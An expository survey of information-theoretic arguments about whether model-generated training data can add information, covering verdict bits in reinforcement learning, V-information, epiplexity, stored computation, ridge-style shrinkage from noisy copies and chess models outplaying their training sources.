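The search is much shorter if the generator already knows some of the digits:

| Digits the generator already knows | Chance that the first guess is right | Average information in the first verdict | Information the server supplies in the whole search |
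|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 0.00002 bits | 20 bits |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 0.011 bits | 10 bits |
| 16 | 1 in 16 | 0.34 bits | 4 bits |
| 19 | 1 in 2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

So a verdict on a guess is most informative when the generator has the least left to learn. Yueksel (2026) proves in *Verification with Transfer* that when every k-bit answer is equally likely, it can take 2ᵏ − 1 verdicts to be certain of the right one. Each well-chosen bit from another source halves the number of verdicts needed. If the server answered questions about single digits, 20 answers would be enough.

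Reinforcement learning can improve a model quickly despite supplying few bits. The blog post *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) suggests this is because every bit of a verdict concerns success at the task. Most of the bits in ordinary text concern something else, such as which of two synonyms the writer happened to choose. On this account, which the post calls speculative, a few bits can perfect a skill that a model almost has but could never teach it a language from scratch.

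Li and colleagues make the related point that when M answers to a question are equally good, a student who learns to reproduce one of them uses up to log₂ M bits to learn which one the teacher happened to write. With 1,024 acceptable proofs, that is up to 10 bits that don't matter. A verdict is the same for every acceptable proof, so a student learning from verdicts uses no bits on this choice. Li and colleagues argue that skills learned from verdicts transfer better for this reason.

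But they measure efficiency by the share of bits that matter for the task, not by the number of bits. Only one password is correct, so telling the program the password wastes no bits. It also immediately gives the program information that would take half a million guesses to get from the verdicts.

### Comments, corrections and popularity

People who read generated text often do more than accept or reject it. A 300-word answer contains 45,150 passages of consecutive words, so a reader who marks one as wrong can convey up to 15 bits, and a written reason can add more. Gwern considers pointing out mistakes especially valuable.

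CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, asked annotators to mark the passages they liked and disliked and to say why. The model then rewrote the disliked passages one by one, and each rewrite became a training example. This worked better than asking annotators which of two answers they preferred. It also worked better than rewriting whole answers, which suggests that it matters which part of the text the feedback is about, as well as how much information the feedback contains.

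Ordinary users supply similar information when they edit a draft. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) identify three kinds of feedback in an edit: the user prefers the new version to the old, the new version is an example of a good answer, and the amount of editing shows how bad the draft was. In their tests, a method that learned from all three outperformed methods that used only one.

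Users' choices are a less dependable input if the model influences the users. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a loop in which people pick the outputs they like, the model trains on those picks, and people gradually come to like what the model produces. If the model trains only on these picks, whatever had an advantage at the start eventually crowds out everything else. Adding enough outside data in every round prevents this.

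### Prompts, documents and teachers

A prompt can bring in new information even when the output isn't filtered. Suppose a landlord asks a model to turn some notes into a letter to the tenants. The letter gives the date a plumber will replace the boiler, and that date was in the notes but not in the model's weights. Another model that later trains on the letter could learn the date, even though the letter was written by a model.

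Documents that software retrieves during generation also bring in new information. Gwern imagines using GPT-3 to write a blog post from a private database that no other model may ever access, so the post could be the only trace of the database that later models see. Some tools, such as a chess engine that chooses a move, instead supply results that follow from what the model already had. Gwern also notes that generated text can store computation, but accounting for this requires a different measure of information.

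A generator can also be used to train another model, in which case the new information comes from the generator's own training data, some of which may no longer exist. Gwern reports that OpenAI says it has deleted the datasets used to train GPT-3, so GPT-3's outputs may preserve facts from books that newer models never saw. A model trained on human ratings from 2020 can also still imitate those ratings, although nobody can hire people today to rate answers as they would have then.

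Privacy research provides direct evidence that generated text passes on information from its generator's training data. *The Canary's Echo* (2025) planted unusual records, called canaries, in a generator's training data and tested whether someone who saw only the generated text could work out which canaries the data had contained. The text leaked significant information about them. Such leakage is dangerous if the records are medical, but it is also how a student model learns facts from a teacher.

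### New to whom?

Whether a text contains new information depends on what its reader already has. If K is everything the reader has, the text T adds I(W;T|K) bits about W.

The coin toss with two clerks shows how much the answer can vary. Each clerk records the toss correctly 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. Suppose a program copies the second clerk's record exactly into a text.

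| What the reader already has | What the text adds about the toss |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.53 bits |
| The first clerk's record | 0.21 bits |
| The second clerk's record | 0 bits |
| A clear view of the coin | 0 bits |

The same generated page can therefore add nothing relative to one choice of K and add new information relative to another. On the strict view, K is the generator's weights, the prompt and the filter's record. For a model in training, K is its current weights, which is why Li and colleagues' formula for each round conditions on Z_t.

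The same rule applies to statistical inference. Data that analysts generate from their own sample adds no information, but Dale and colleagues show that data generated by someone else can help if the analysts know how much real information was used to generate it.

### Gan and Liu's reverse bottleneck

Gan and Liu (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Synthetic Data in LLM Post-Training*, try to build the generator's contribution into a bound on how well the student model will do on new examples. In their setup, a few real examples go into a prompt, the generator writes many more, and the student trains on the results. They assume that each output is a sum of two parts, h from the prompt and g from the generator. They define the information gain as

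ΔI = H(output) − I(h;output)

This equals H(output|h), the unpredictability left in the output once h is known. Processing normally narrows the flow of information, like a bottleneck. Here the generator widens it, so Gan and Liu call the effect a reverse bottleneck.

They then bound the mutual information between the generated data and the student's weights:

I(data;weights) ≤ −ΔI + B + H(e) + δ

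Here e is the random variable from which the generator's part g is computed. B measures how much the weights retain about the prompt and the generator, and δ covers the effects of prompting and data cleaning. Under some technical conditions, the gap between a model's error on training data and on new data shrinks as this mutual information falls. Gan and Liu conclude that a larger information gain leads to better generalization.

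That conclusion requires ΔI to rise while the other terms stay fixed, which is difficult given how the terms are defined. Once h is known, the only remaining uncertainty in the output comes from g, so ΔI cannot exceed H(e). A generator that contributes more variety will usually raise both ΔI and H(e), which have opposite signs in the bound.

The proof also assumes that the weights retain no more information about the output than they retain about h and g separately. This can fail, as with the staircase lamp, whose state gives no information about either switch alone but depends on both together. Gan and Liu's assumption that outputs affect the weights only through e would make this step valid, but then the prompt's part of the output would have no influence of its own on training.

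Even if the bound holds, ΔI counts all unpredictability that the prompt doesn't explain, including random noise, so it doesn't measure information about the world. Gan and Liu's full bound, however, penalizes noise through a separate term for the distance between the generator's distribution and the target. The bound also limits only the gap between two errors, so a student that learned nothing from the data could have a small gap and still perform badly.

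The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) summarizes the result as showing that generalization can improve if the generator provides enough new information, and *BridgeAlign* (2026) uses it to justify a method for generating training data. That reading is reasonable if "new" means information about the task that the student lacks, but ΔI doesn't distinguish that information from noise.

In Gan and Liu's simulation, the generator does have information that the student lacks. They scattered points in several clusters on a plane and took real examples from only some of the clusters. They built all of the clusters into the generator, along with some irrelevant ones, so it could supply the clusters missing from the real examples. Training on generated points helped more when more clusters were missing, and less when the generator had more irrelevant ones.

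## The view that computation makes information usable

The number 8,633 is the product of two primes, 89 and 97. Anyone with enough time can work this out, so by Shannon's measure a friend who tells you the factors gives you zero bits. In mutual information, everything that follows from the data counts as already known, however long it would take to derive. Some researchers argue that a limit on this quantity has little bearing on people or language models, which have limited time and computing power. They say a generator that does a long calculation and prints the result can give its readers information they could not otherwise have used, even though the result follows from its inputs.

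People who hold this view propose other measures of information that depend on what the reader can compute. The data-processing inequality does not hold for these measures.

### Predictive V-information

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) replaces Shannon's ideal reader with one limited to a set of prediction methods, called a predictive family, V. This family might contain all straight-line formulas, all neural networks of a certain size, or all programs that finish within an hour.

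Let W be the fact the reader wants to predict and D the data. Each method f in V takes the data and gives a probability to every possible value of W. The reader's remaining uncertainty is the average penalty under the best available method:

H_V(W|D) = min over f in V of the average of log₂ 1/f[D](W)

Here f[D](W) is the probability that the method gave to the value that turned out to be true. A method that gave it a probability of 1 has no penalty, and one that gave it 0.5 has a penalty of one bit. The predictive V-information from D to W is the amount by which the data reduce the average penalty:

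I_V(D→W) = H_V(W|∅) − H_V(W|D)

The symbol ∅ means that the reader predicts without any data. The definition also requires that the reader be able to ignore the data, so seeing them never makes the best prediction worse. As a result, V-information is never negative, and it is zero when D and W are independent. If V contains every possible function, V-information equals mutual information.

The staircase lamp shows how mutual information and V-information can differ. Its two switches together carry one bit of mutual information about the lamp, but neither carries any alone, so a reader who can look at only one switch has zero V-information. Suppose we replace the downstairs switch with a card that says whether the switches match. The card and the upstairs switch together still carry one bit of mutual information, but a reader who looks only at the card now has one bit of V-information, because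 the card's author has already compared the switches.

### Decrypting a message

Xu and colleagues give the example of a message encrypted with RSA, a system in which a public key, which anyone may know, encrypts messages and a private key decrypts them. The public key determines the private key, but finding the private key by any known method on an ordinary computer takes an impractical amount of computation. Someone with the public key and unlimited computing power could turn the encrypted text into the plain text or the reverse. Both versions therefore carry the same mutual information about anything else, such as an opponent's plans.

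Let D be the encrypted text, g the decryption and W the opponent's plans, and let V contain only ordinary methods of analyzing language. Then

I_V(g(D)→W) > I_V(D→W) ≈ 0

Decryption has increased the usable information, which the data-processing inequality would forbid if it applied to this measure.

The inequality fails because V may not contain the method "process the data, then predict". A reader with unlimited computing power who has D can compute g(D) and use whatever method works best on it, so being given g(D) adds no advantage. A reader with limited methods may be unable to compute g, and then being given g(D) helps.

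This also shows when the inequality still holds. If, for every method f in V, the two-step method f(g(D)) is also in V, then

I_V(g(D)→W) ≤ I_V(D→W)

Decryption adds no usable information for a reader who could have decrypted the message. *Data Checklist* (2024), which uses V-information to test datasets, also says that processing can make existing information more usable but does not create any.

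A small experiment in *Restoring Task-Relevant Information in Synthetic Data* used pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Shuffling the pixels greatly reduced the information that an image-recognition network could use. A second network then processed the shuffled pictures and partly restored this usable information. A shuffle that uses the same order for every picture loses no mutual information, since anyone who knows the order can reverse it.

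Unlike mutual information, V-information also depends on direction. Multiplying 89 by 97 is quick, but finding the factors of 8,633 takes longer, and the difference is enormous for numbers with hundreds of digits. A reader can therefore predict the product from the factors much more easily than the factors from the product.

### What a processing step can bring with it

In a blog post, Nottingham objects that information can enter through the choice of processing step. One paper Nottingham criticizes is *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021), which limits the reader's data instead of the reader's methods. The reader starts with beliefs, updates them on a finite sample, and makes predictions, which Pimentel and Cotterell score against the true probabilities.

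Such a reader can predict worse after receiving data. Suppose two fair coins are independent, but the reader believes they are twice as likely to match as to differ. The reader's average penalty for predicting the second coin is 1 bit before seeing the first and about 1.085 bits after, so in this measure the first coin carries −0.085 bits of information about the second.

Processing can help this reader too. Nottingham describes Pimentel and Cotterell's proof, in which the reader sees random counts without knowing their true mean, and the processing step subtracts that mean. Nottingham points out that the step therefore supplies information as well as doing arithmetic. In a mutual information calculation, the mean would count as another input.

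Nottingham makes a similar objection to the encryption example, arguing that someone who tries every possible key needs to know the language of the message to recognize the right result. That is often true of other ciphers, but not of RSA with a known public key. The public key determines the private key, so finding the private key takes only computation.

The objection matters more for trained models. Pimentel and Cotterell discuss BERT, a language model that converts sentences into lists of numbers. These lists contain no more mutual information about a task than the sentences did, but they are often much more useful to other programs. Part of the benefit may come from BERT's training data, which the calculation leaves out when it treats BERT as a fixed function. The same is true of generated text. If a student learns more from a model's explanation than from the textbook, V-information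 does not show whether the model did some of the reasoning for the student or added information that the textbook lacked.

V-information can exceed mutual information. Suppose W is close to −10 half the time and close to 10 the other half, and D identifies which. D can carry at most one bit about which group W belongs to. Suppose also that the reader can predict only with a bell curve whose variance is fixed at ½. Without D, the reader does best by centering the curve on 0, where W almost never falls. Learning D then reduces the average penalty by 100 nats, or about 144 bits. Almost all of that reduction reflects how poor the reader's first prediction was. Pimentel and Cotterell prove that their own measure stays below mutual information if the reader's prediction without the data is at least as close to the truth as the average of the predictions with it.

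### Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy

V-information measures how much a dataset improves a reader's predictions of something else. Finzi and colleagues wanted to measure how much a learner with limited computing power can learn from the dataset itself, so they divided it into patterns the learner can find and a remainder that looks random.

Start with a time limit t, and consider every program that can calculate the probability of any possible dataset, and draw samples, within that time. For each program, add its own length in bits to the average number of bits needed to encode the data using its probabilities. Let P* be the program with the smallest total. Then

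S_t(X) = length of P*

H_t(X) = average of log₂ 1/P*(X)

S_t is the epiplexity (short for "epistemic complexity"), and H_t is the time-bounded entropy. The best program includes a rule only if the rule shortens the encoded data by more bits than it adds to the program.

The best model of a million fair coin flips is a very short program that gives every sequence the same probability, so the flips have almost no epiplexity and about a million bits of time-bounded entropy. A long string of alternating zeros and ones has little of either. A large collection of novels has a great deal of both, because a long program can predict grammar and plot, but nobody can predict every word.

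No one can search all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimated epiplexity by training neural networks. At each step of training, the loss is roughly the number of bits the network needs to encode the next piece of data. They add up the difference between the loss at each step and the loss of the finished network on the same data:

S ≈ Σ (log₂ 1/P_i(Z_i) − log₂ 1/P_M(Z_i))

Here Z_i is the piece of data at step i, P_i is the network before it trains on that piece, and P_M is the finished network. On a graph, this is the area between the training curve and its final level. The area is small for random data, because the loss never falls, and for very simple data, because it falls almost at once.

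This estimate is approximate. A more rigorous method, in which one network learns from another's samples, usually gives figures several times smaller. The two methods generally ranked the datasets in the same order by epiplexity. Using the more rigorous method, Finzi and colleagues found more epiplexity in web text than in chess games or small images. Over 99% of the information in the images was random detail.

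### Random numbers from a short seed

A pseudorandom generator is a program that turns a short random seed into a much longer string that looks random. More precisely, no test that runs in polynomial time can distinguish the string from true random bits by more than a negligible margin, ε. (Polynomial time means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input.)

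Suppose the generator G turns k random bits into n bits. The output has at most k bits of Shannon entropy, because the seed determines it. Finzi and colleagues prove that for a reader limited to polynomial time,

n − 2 − nε < H_poly(G(seed)) ≤ n + c

S_poly(G(seed)) ≤ c + nε

where c is a constant. If a secure generator stretches a 256-bit seed to a million bits, the output has at most 256 bits of Shannon entropy but nearly a million bits of time-bounded entropy. Its epiplexity is close to zero.

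The proof turns a good prediction program into a test. Suppose a fast program P gives some n-bit strings a probability of at least 2^−(n−r), so that it can encode them with at least r bits fewer than the usual n. There can be at most 2^(n−r) such strings, since their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so a truly random string is one of them with probability at most 2⁻ʳ. If the generator's output were one of them with probability greater than 2⁻ʳ + ε, P could be used to distinguish it from random bits. Adding up the bounds 2⁻ʳ + ε for every r from 1 to n shows that P can save at most about 1 + nε bits on average.

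The theorem shows that a deterministic program can greatly increase time-bounded entropy. But the added entropy is only noise to this reader, with no learnable structure, so the result does not undermine the strict view's claim that a random seed adds no information about the subject of a text. The theorem also assumes that secure pseudorandom generators exist, which cryptographers rely on but nobody has proved.

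Finzi and colleagues prove a much weaker theorem about learnable structure. It shows that, under a similar assumption, there are datasets whose epiplexity grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their length. They describe this as a very modest amount compared with what they estimate in natural data. The evidence that simple programs can produce a lot of learnable structure comes mainly from experiments.

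### Three rules for a row of cells

One experiment used elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of cells that are either on or off. At every step, a fixed rule determines each cell's next state from the current states of that cell and its two neighbors. There are 256 possible rules.

Finzi and colleagues started with random rows of 64 cells, applied a rule 48 times, and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. They did this for three rules, with datasets of 100 million tokens. The first row and the rule determine the last row exactly, so the Shannon entropy of the last row given the first is zero for all three rules.

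| Rule | Next state of a cell | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The opposite of its left neighbor | Low | Low |
| 30 | Its left neighbor's state, reversed if the cell or its right neighbor is on | Maximal | Almost none |
| 54 | Its own state, reversed if either neighbor is on | Medium | High |

Rule 15 is easy because the 48 reversals cancel out. If the row wraps around at the ends, the result is the original row moved 48 places to the right. The models quickly learned to predict this. They made no progress on rule 30, but they kept improving slowly on rule 54 as training continued. Rule 54 produces patterns that move along the row and collide, so a model can learn to predict some of the result without calculating every step.

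All three programs are tiny and run for the same number of steps, but the models learned much only from rule 54's output. So computation alone isn't enough to produce useful training data. Finzi and colleagues suggest generating data with functions that have no simple, fast inverse. Being hard to invert can't be enough either, since researchers believe rule 30 is hard to reverse, and its output was effectively noise for the models.

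A learner may also need a skill that the program generating its data does not have. In another experiment, a program made random tables of the transition probabilities between eight symbols. It printed each table with some entries missing, followed by 512 symbols generated from the full table. To predict the symbols well, a model had to use the entries it could see and estimate the others from the sequence. The program had the full table, so it never had to estimate anything. The data had more epiplexity when part of the table was missing than when all or none of it was.

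### Computation stored in text

Every number in a printed table of logarithms follows from the definition of a logarithm, but the table could save a navigator hours of arithmetic. Gwern's essay *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good* argues that generated text can store computation in a similar way, and that training can transfer it to a model's weights.

Gwern's main example is chess. A developer could have the chess engine Stockfish play a large number of games and train a language model on the records. The model could then play fast chess quite well without searching through possible moves. A simple search program, given the rules of chess and enough computing power, could find moves at least as good as those in the records. So, according to Gwern, training on the records stores computation in the weights rather than information.

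The same can happen when a model tries a problem many times and trains on its best answer. Suppose it solves a problem in one attempt out of five. Ten independent attempts will then include at least one correct answer about 89% of the time. If training on these answers succeeds, the model may later need only one attempt to do what previously took ten. However, something has to identify the correct answer, and some of the improvement may come from information that this filter adds.

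Generated text can also store the results of reading. Gwern suggests that a model could read a large collection of documents, pick out the relevant passages and write an answer. A later model could then train on the passages and the answer without processing the whole collection.

Stored computation is most clearly useful where a fixed set of rules determines the right answer. It cannot replace a missing observation.

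### The ceiling and what a reader can reach

Zenil and colleagues accept that finite readers can benefit from computation, but they reply that the data-processing inequality still limits how much information is available. More computation lets a reader access more of the information within that limit.

They give the example of a list with n positions, all containing 0 except for one that contains 1. The full list determines where the 1 is, so it carries log₂ n bits about its position. A reader who has time to inspect only b positions learns, on average,

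log₂ n − ((n−b)/n) log₂(n−b)

With 1,024 positions, the full list carries 10 bits. Half the time, a reader who inspects 512 of them finds the 1 and gains all 10 bits. Otherwise, 512 possibilities remain and the reader gains only one bit, so the average gain is 5.5 bits.

| Positions inspected | Average information gained |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 bits |
| 256 | 2.8 bits |
| 512 | 5.5 bits |
| 768 | 8 bits |
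| 1,023 | 10 bits |

The arithmetic is the same as for guessing a password, but the password was stored on a server, and the server's replies gave the program new information. Here the list already contains the answer, and the reader only has to look for it.

Zenil and colleagues define accessible information for any kind of limited procedure. Let A_b be the set of procedures that a reader can carry out with budget b. Then

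I_b(W;D) = the largest value of I(W;A(D)) for any A in A_b

Accessible information can increase or stay the same as the budget grows, but unlike V-information, it can never exceed the mutual information I(W;D).

They also tested the effect of a larger search on the same evidence. They chose 48 short programs from a set of 11,250 and had each produce a sequence of zeros and ones. Prediction methods saw the first 16 digits of each sequence and had to predict the next 64. Methods that searched for programs consistent with those 16 digits became more accurate as they considered longer programs. With the largest search, the best of these methods got 75% of the digits right on average. A small neural network trained only on the 16 digits got 54%, little better than guessing.

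The search methods had another advantage, because Zenil and colleagues had given them the language the programs were written in, so comparing them with the neural network does not isolate the effect of computation. The search methods also improved as their budget grew, which is better evidence of that effect.

Zenil and colleagues conclude that the data-processing inequality cannot show which of two methods will extract more information from the same evidence, since both have the same upper limit. They also distinguish searching existing evidence from making a new measurement, which can raise that limit.

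### Different readers and different tasks

These measures depend on the reader, so a text does not add one fixed amount of usable information. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) gives the example of a program that simulates market crises. The program's output may have high epiplexity for a model that has to learn the patterns, but almost none for a model that already has the code.

More computing power can also reduce epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues trained two kinds of model on rule 54. The first predicted the last row directly, while the second could work through the intermediate rows. With little compute, the first model did better by learning more and more patterns. Above a certain amount of compute, the second model suddenly did better, probably because it had learned to apply the rule step by step. The best description of the data became much shorter, and the estimated epiplexity fell abruptly.

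Xu and colleagues found that, in practice too, what can be extracted from data depends on which model reads it. Some systems process personal records so that one kind of neural network cannot recover a sensitive detail, such as race or gender. On three datasets, this generally worked against the kind of network used in training, but other kinds could still extract the information.

Finzi and colleagues emphasize that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee that data will be useful for a given task. They trained models on the same chess games in two formats, with the final board position either after the moves or before them. Putting the position first gave the data higher epiplexity, since a model had to infer how the game had reached it. Models trained on this format were better at judging which side was ahead, but no better at solving chess puzzles. Epiplexity also doesn't measure truth, since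 a detailed but made-up railway timetable might contain many patterns for a model to learn.

Epiplexity can still help developers choose training data. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) tested a method that selects data with high epiplexity. A model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on this data got an average of 43.3% of answers right across ten language tasks, more than when it was trained on data chosen by an established method or on unselected data. For a model with 124 million parameters, the new method only matched the established one.

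*PRECOCIAL* (2026) also found mixed results when it pretrained small models on data from many different programs and then trained them on Wikipedia articles. Models pretrained on data with higher epiplexity tended to predict new articles better, with a rank correlation of −0.64 between epiplexity and prediction error. The correlation between the data's unpredictability and prediction error was only −0.08. But epiplexity was less reliable for choosing between similar programs. In two of three automated searches for better programs, a program from an earlier round had higher epiplexity than the final program, even though the final program produced a better model.

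## Does a limit on information limit performance?

A model trained on generated text can outperform the model that wrote it, even if the text adds no information about the world. The data-processing inequality limits only what the best possible learner could get out of the data. Actual learners usually get less, so they can improve without new information. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, report a student model that outperformed its teacher, just after mentioning the argument that this should be impossible because generated text adds no information.

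### A learner that makes the best use of its data

The argument is valid for an ideal learner. For example, if the task is to decide whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog, the Bayes classifier knows the true probability of each answer for every possible photograph and always gives the more probable one. *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2025) proves that processing the photograph first can never lower this classifier's error rate, since the classifier could do the processing itself.

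A learner that has already drawn every correct conclusion from its training data gains nothing from text that a generator produces using only those data and a random seed.

Real learners, even ones as simple as ordinary regression, often fail to make the best possible use of their data.

### Noisy copies and ridge regression

Suppose a farmer wants to know how much an extra kilogram of fertilizer raises the yield of a plot. Two plots get one kilogram less than usual and two get one kilogram more. Their yields, compared with the average, are −3, −1, 1 and 3 kilograms. Ordinary regression fits the line that minimizes the sum of squared errors. If x is the change in fertilizer and y the change in yield, the slope of that line is

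b̂ = Σxy / Σx² = 8/4 = 2

So the estimate is 2 kilograms of yield per kilogram of fertilizer.

Now suppose the farmer makes a great many copies of each of the n = 4 records. In each copy, the farmer adds a random number with mean zero and variance λ/n to the fertilizer figure and leaves the yield alone. Averaged over the copies, Σxy is still 8 because the noise cancels out, but Σx² increases by λ. The slope becomes

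b̂ = Σxy / (Σx² + λ)

With λ = 4, the estimate drops from 2 to 1. *Ridge Regularization* (2020) describes this way of turning ordinary regression into ridge regression, which adds a penalty of λb² to the sum of squared errors. The penalty appears because, for noise ε with mean zero,

average of (y − b(x+ε))² = (y − bx)² + b² · variance of ε

*Joint Embedding vs Reconstruction* (2025) proves the general version for several variables and other random alterations. *The good, the bad and the ugly sides of data augmentation* (2022) likewise treats such alterations as a penalty whose form depends on the data.

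The random numbers have nothing to do with fertilizer, so the copies add no information about it, but the new estimate can still be better. A post on the blog dblalock uses this example to explain how generated data might help a model a little without adding information.

### Why a biased estimate can be better

An estimate can miss the truth in two ways. Its variance is how much it would change if the farmer repeated the experiment in other years, with different weather. Its bias is the difference between the average of those estimates and the true value. The two add up:

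average squared error = variance + bias²

Ordinary regression has no bias here, but with only four plots its variance is large. Ridge regression multiplies the ordinary slope by Σx²/(Σx² + λ), which is less than 1. Pulling an estimate towards zero or another fixed value is called shrinkage. It reduces the variance but introduces bias.

Suppose the true effect is 1 kilogram, and weather and soil make yields vary with a standard deviation of 2 kilograms. The table shows the average squared error for different amounts of noise in the copies.

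| Standard deviation of the added noise | Ordinary slope multiplied by | Variance | Squared bias | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

The right amount of noise halves the average squared error. But if the true effect were 3 kilograms, the same noise would increase that error from 1 to 2.5. A small enough amount of noise always helps, but how small depends on the true effect, which the farmer doesn't know. A farmer who chooses the amount based on experience with other fields adds outside information.

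Shrinkage doesn't always need such experience. In 1961 Willard James and Charles Stein studied how to estimate three or more quantities at once, each measured with normally distributed noise of the same known variance. They proved that shrinking all the measurements by a factor computed from those measurements gives a smaller average total squared error than leaving them alone, whatever the true values are.

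### A generator that smooths its data

A generator can have a similar effect when it smooths out accidents in its training data. Huang, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models*, found this in computational chemistry. They studied an energy difference in a large molecule that fluctuates as the surrounding atoms move. Simulating the atoms is slow, so they simulated only 0.1 nanoseconds and trained a diffusion model on the result. (A diffusion model generates data by starting from random noise and removing the noise in many steps.)

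They then used the generated fluctuations to estimate statistics such as how quickly a fluctuation dies away, and compared the estimates with a reference from 10 nanoseconds of real simulation. The estimates were as accurate as those from 0.25 to 0.50 nanoseconds of real simulation, which is 2.5 to 5 times the amount of training data. The error stopped falling after about 4 nanoseconds of generated data, whereas it kept falling with more real data.

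Generated data add no Fisher information to the data the generator learned from, so they cannot improve the best unbiased estimate. Huang and colleagues therefore attribute the gain to bias. They divide the average squared error into three parts:

error = sampling variance + training variance + bias²

The sampling variance comes from drawing a limited number of generated examples, and the training variance comes from the particular training data and the random choices made in training. Generating more examples removes only the sampling variance.

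The student's coin program only resamples the original tosses, so it adds no bias that could improve the estimate. Suppose the student instead adds ten imaginary heads and ten imaginary tails to the record of 60 heads in 100 tosses before fitting the program. The estimated probability of heads is then 70/120, or about 0.583. This method reduces the typical error of the estimate from 0.05 to 0.042 for a fair coin, but increases it from 0.04 to 0.06 for a coin that lands heads 80% of the time.

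Smoothing can also ruin generated data. Among the other models that Huang and colleagues tested, two learned to predict a single best value for the next point. When the next point was hard to predict, they produced something close to the average, so the fluctuations in their output were much too small.

The diffusion model's gain may not have come entirely from the 0.1 nanoseconds of training data. Huang and colleagues judged settings such as the length of the training sequences against the 10-nanosecond reference, so the choice of settings could have added some outside information. The same settings worked about equally well on 14 other shapes of the molecule, which suggests the choice wasn't tailored to one reference. The range of 0.25 to 0.50 nanoseconds comes from four generators trained on the same 0.1 nanoseconds, so it doesn't show how much the gain would vary with different training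 data.

### Processing that helps a classifier

Turgeman and Tirer's second result concerns a classifier that learns from examples. They assume two equally common classes with means μ and −μ, each normally distributed in d dimensions with the same variance σ² in every direction. The classifier estimates each mean from N labelled examples and assigns a new case to the class whose estimated mean is nearer. With unlimited examples, it becomes the Bayes classifier.

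Let S = ‖μ‖²/σ², which measures how well separated the classes are, and let Q(x) be the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x. When d is large, the error rate is approximately

Q( √S / √(1 + (d/(2S) + 1)/N + d/(4SN²)) )

The processing step reduces each case from d dimensions to k without moving the class means closer together. The same formula then applies with k in place of d. Since the error rate increases with the number of dimensions, processing lowers it for every finite N. Each extra dimension contains only noise, but the classifier still has to estimate the means in it, and the estimation errors add up.

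Putting d = 2,000, k = 1,000 and S = 2.25 into the formula gives these error rates:

| Labelled examples per class | Without processing | With processing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 41.4% | 38.1% |
| 100 | 26.1% | 20.2% |
| 1,000 | 10.6% | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 7.1% | 6.9% |
| Unlimited | 6.7% | 6.7% |

Processing helps most at intermediate sample sizes. With very few examples, the classifier is close to guessing with or without it, and with very many, the processing is unnecessary.

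This is a less pure counterexample than ridge regression, because the processing step has to preserve the direction of μ, and the labelled examples don't determine that direction exactly. Turgeman and Tirer show how to learn a suitable step from unlabelled examples, but these are an additional input. In one of their experiments, removing noise from photographs helped a neural network classify them, but the noise-removal program had been trained on 15,000 clean photographs that the classifier was not given. They found similar results when they trained the program without clean photographs.

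### Chess players and their imitator

A model can also outperform the people whose work it learned from, even without shrinkage, because their combined work can contain more information than any one of them has. If three clerks each record the same coin toss correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, the majority is right 97.2% of the time.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues demonstrated this with chess in *Transcendence* (2024). They trained three models to predict the next move in games from the website Lichess. Each model saw only games between players rated up to a limit, which was 1000, 1300 or 1500. At a temperature of 0.001, which almost always selects the most probable move, the 1000 and 1300 models played at about 1500. The 1500 model did not surpass the best players in its training data.

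Zhang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, sampling at a temperature of 1 cannot produce this effect. If every player is equally likely to supply the move in any position, a perfect imitator plays each move as often as the players do on average. Its average score is therefore the average of the players' scores, which cannot exceed the best player's score.

Lowering the temperature turns the average into something like a majority vote. Suppose ten players each understand a different kind of endgame and choose at random among 20 legal moves in every other kind. In any endgame, one player finds the best move and the other nine guess, so the imitator gives the best move a probability of 14.5% and each other move 4.5%. At a temperature of 1 it usually plays badly, but at a very low temperature it plays every endgame perfectly, which none of the ten players can do.

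This works only if the players make different mistakes. If most of them make the same mistake, lowering the temperature makes the model repeat it every time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this explains the third model's failure. In common positions, moves varied most among players rated up to 1000, less among those rated up to 1300, and least among those rated up to 1500. The explanation is plausible, but three training sets are too few to establish it.

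For the model trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched the chess engine Stockfish's top choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. Most of the benefit came from large improvements in a few positions, as one would expect if the model was avoiding occasional blunders. Zhang and colleagues say their results are not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts.

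A follow-up paper, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes three ways a model can outperform its sources: removing their errors, selecting the right expert for each question, and generalizing to tasks beyond any one expert. It studies all three with simulated experts who know different parts of a network of facts, and finds that several kinds of diversity in the training data help.

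### Ensembles and students trained on the same text

Language models, too, often make poor use of limited data. Kim and colleagues trained models on 200 million tokens of web text, with no limit on computing power. They measured the loss, which is the average penalty for predicting tokens, on web text that they had kept out of training. Training on the same text too many times increased the loss, because the models fitted accidental details.

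One remedy was weight decay, which pulls a model's weights towards zero during training. For the largest models, the best setting was about 30 times the usual one. Another remedy was an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several models trained on the same text with different random starting weights and document orders. The models differ because of random numbers, so training more of them adds no information about language, but combining their predictions cancels out some of their individual errors.

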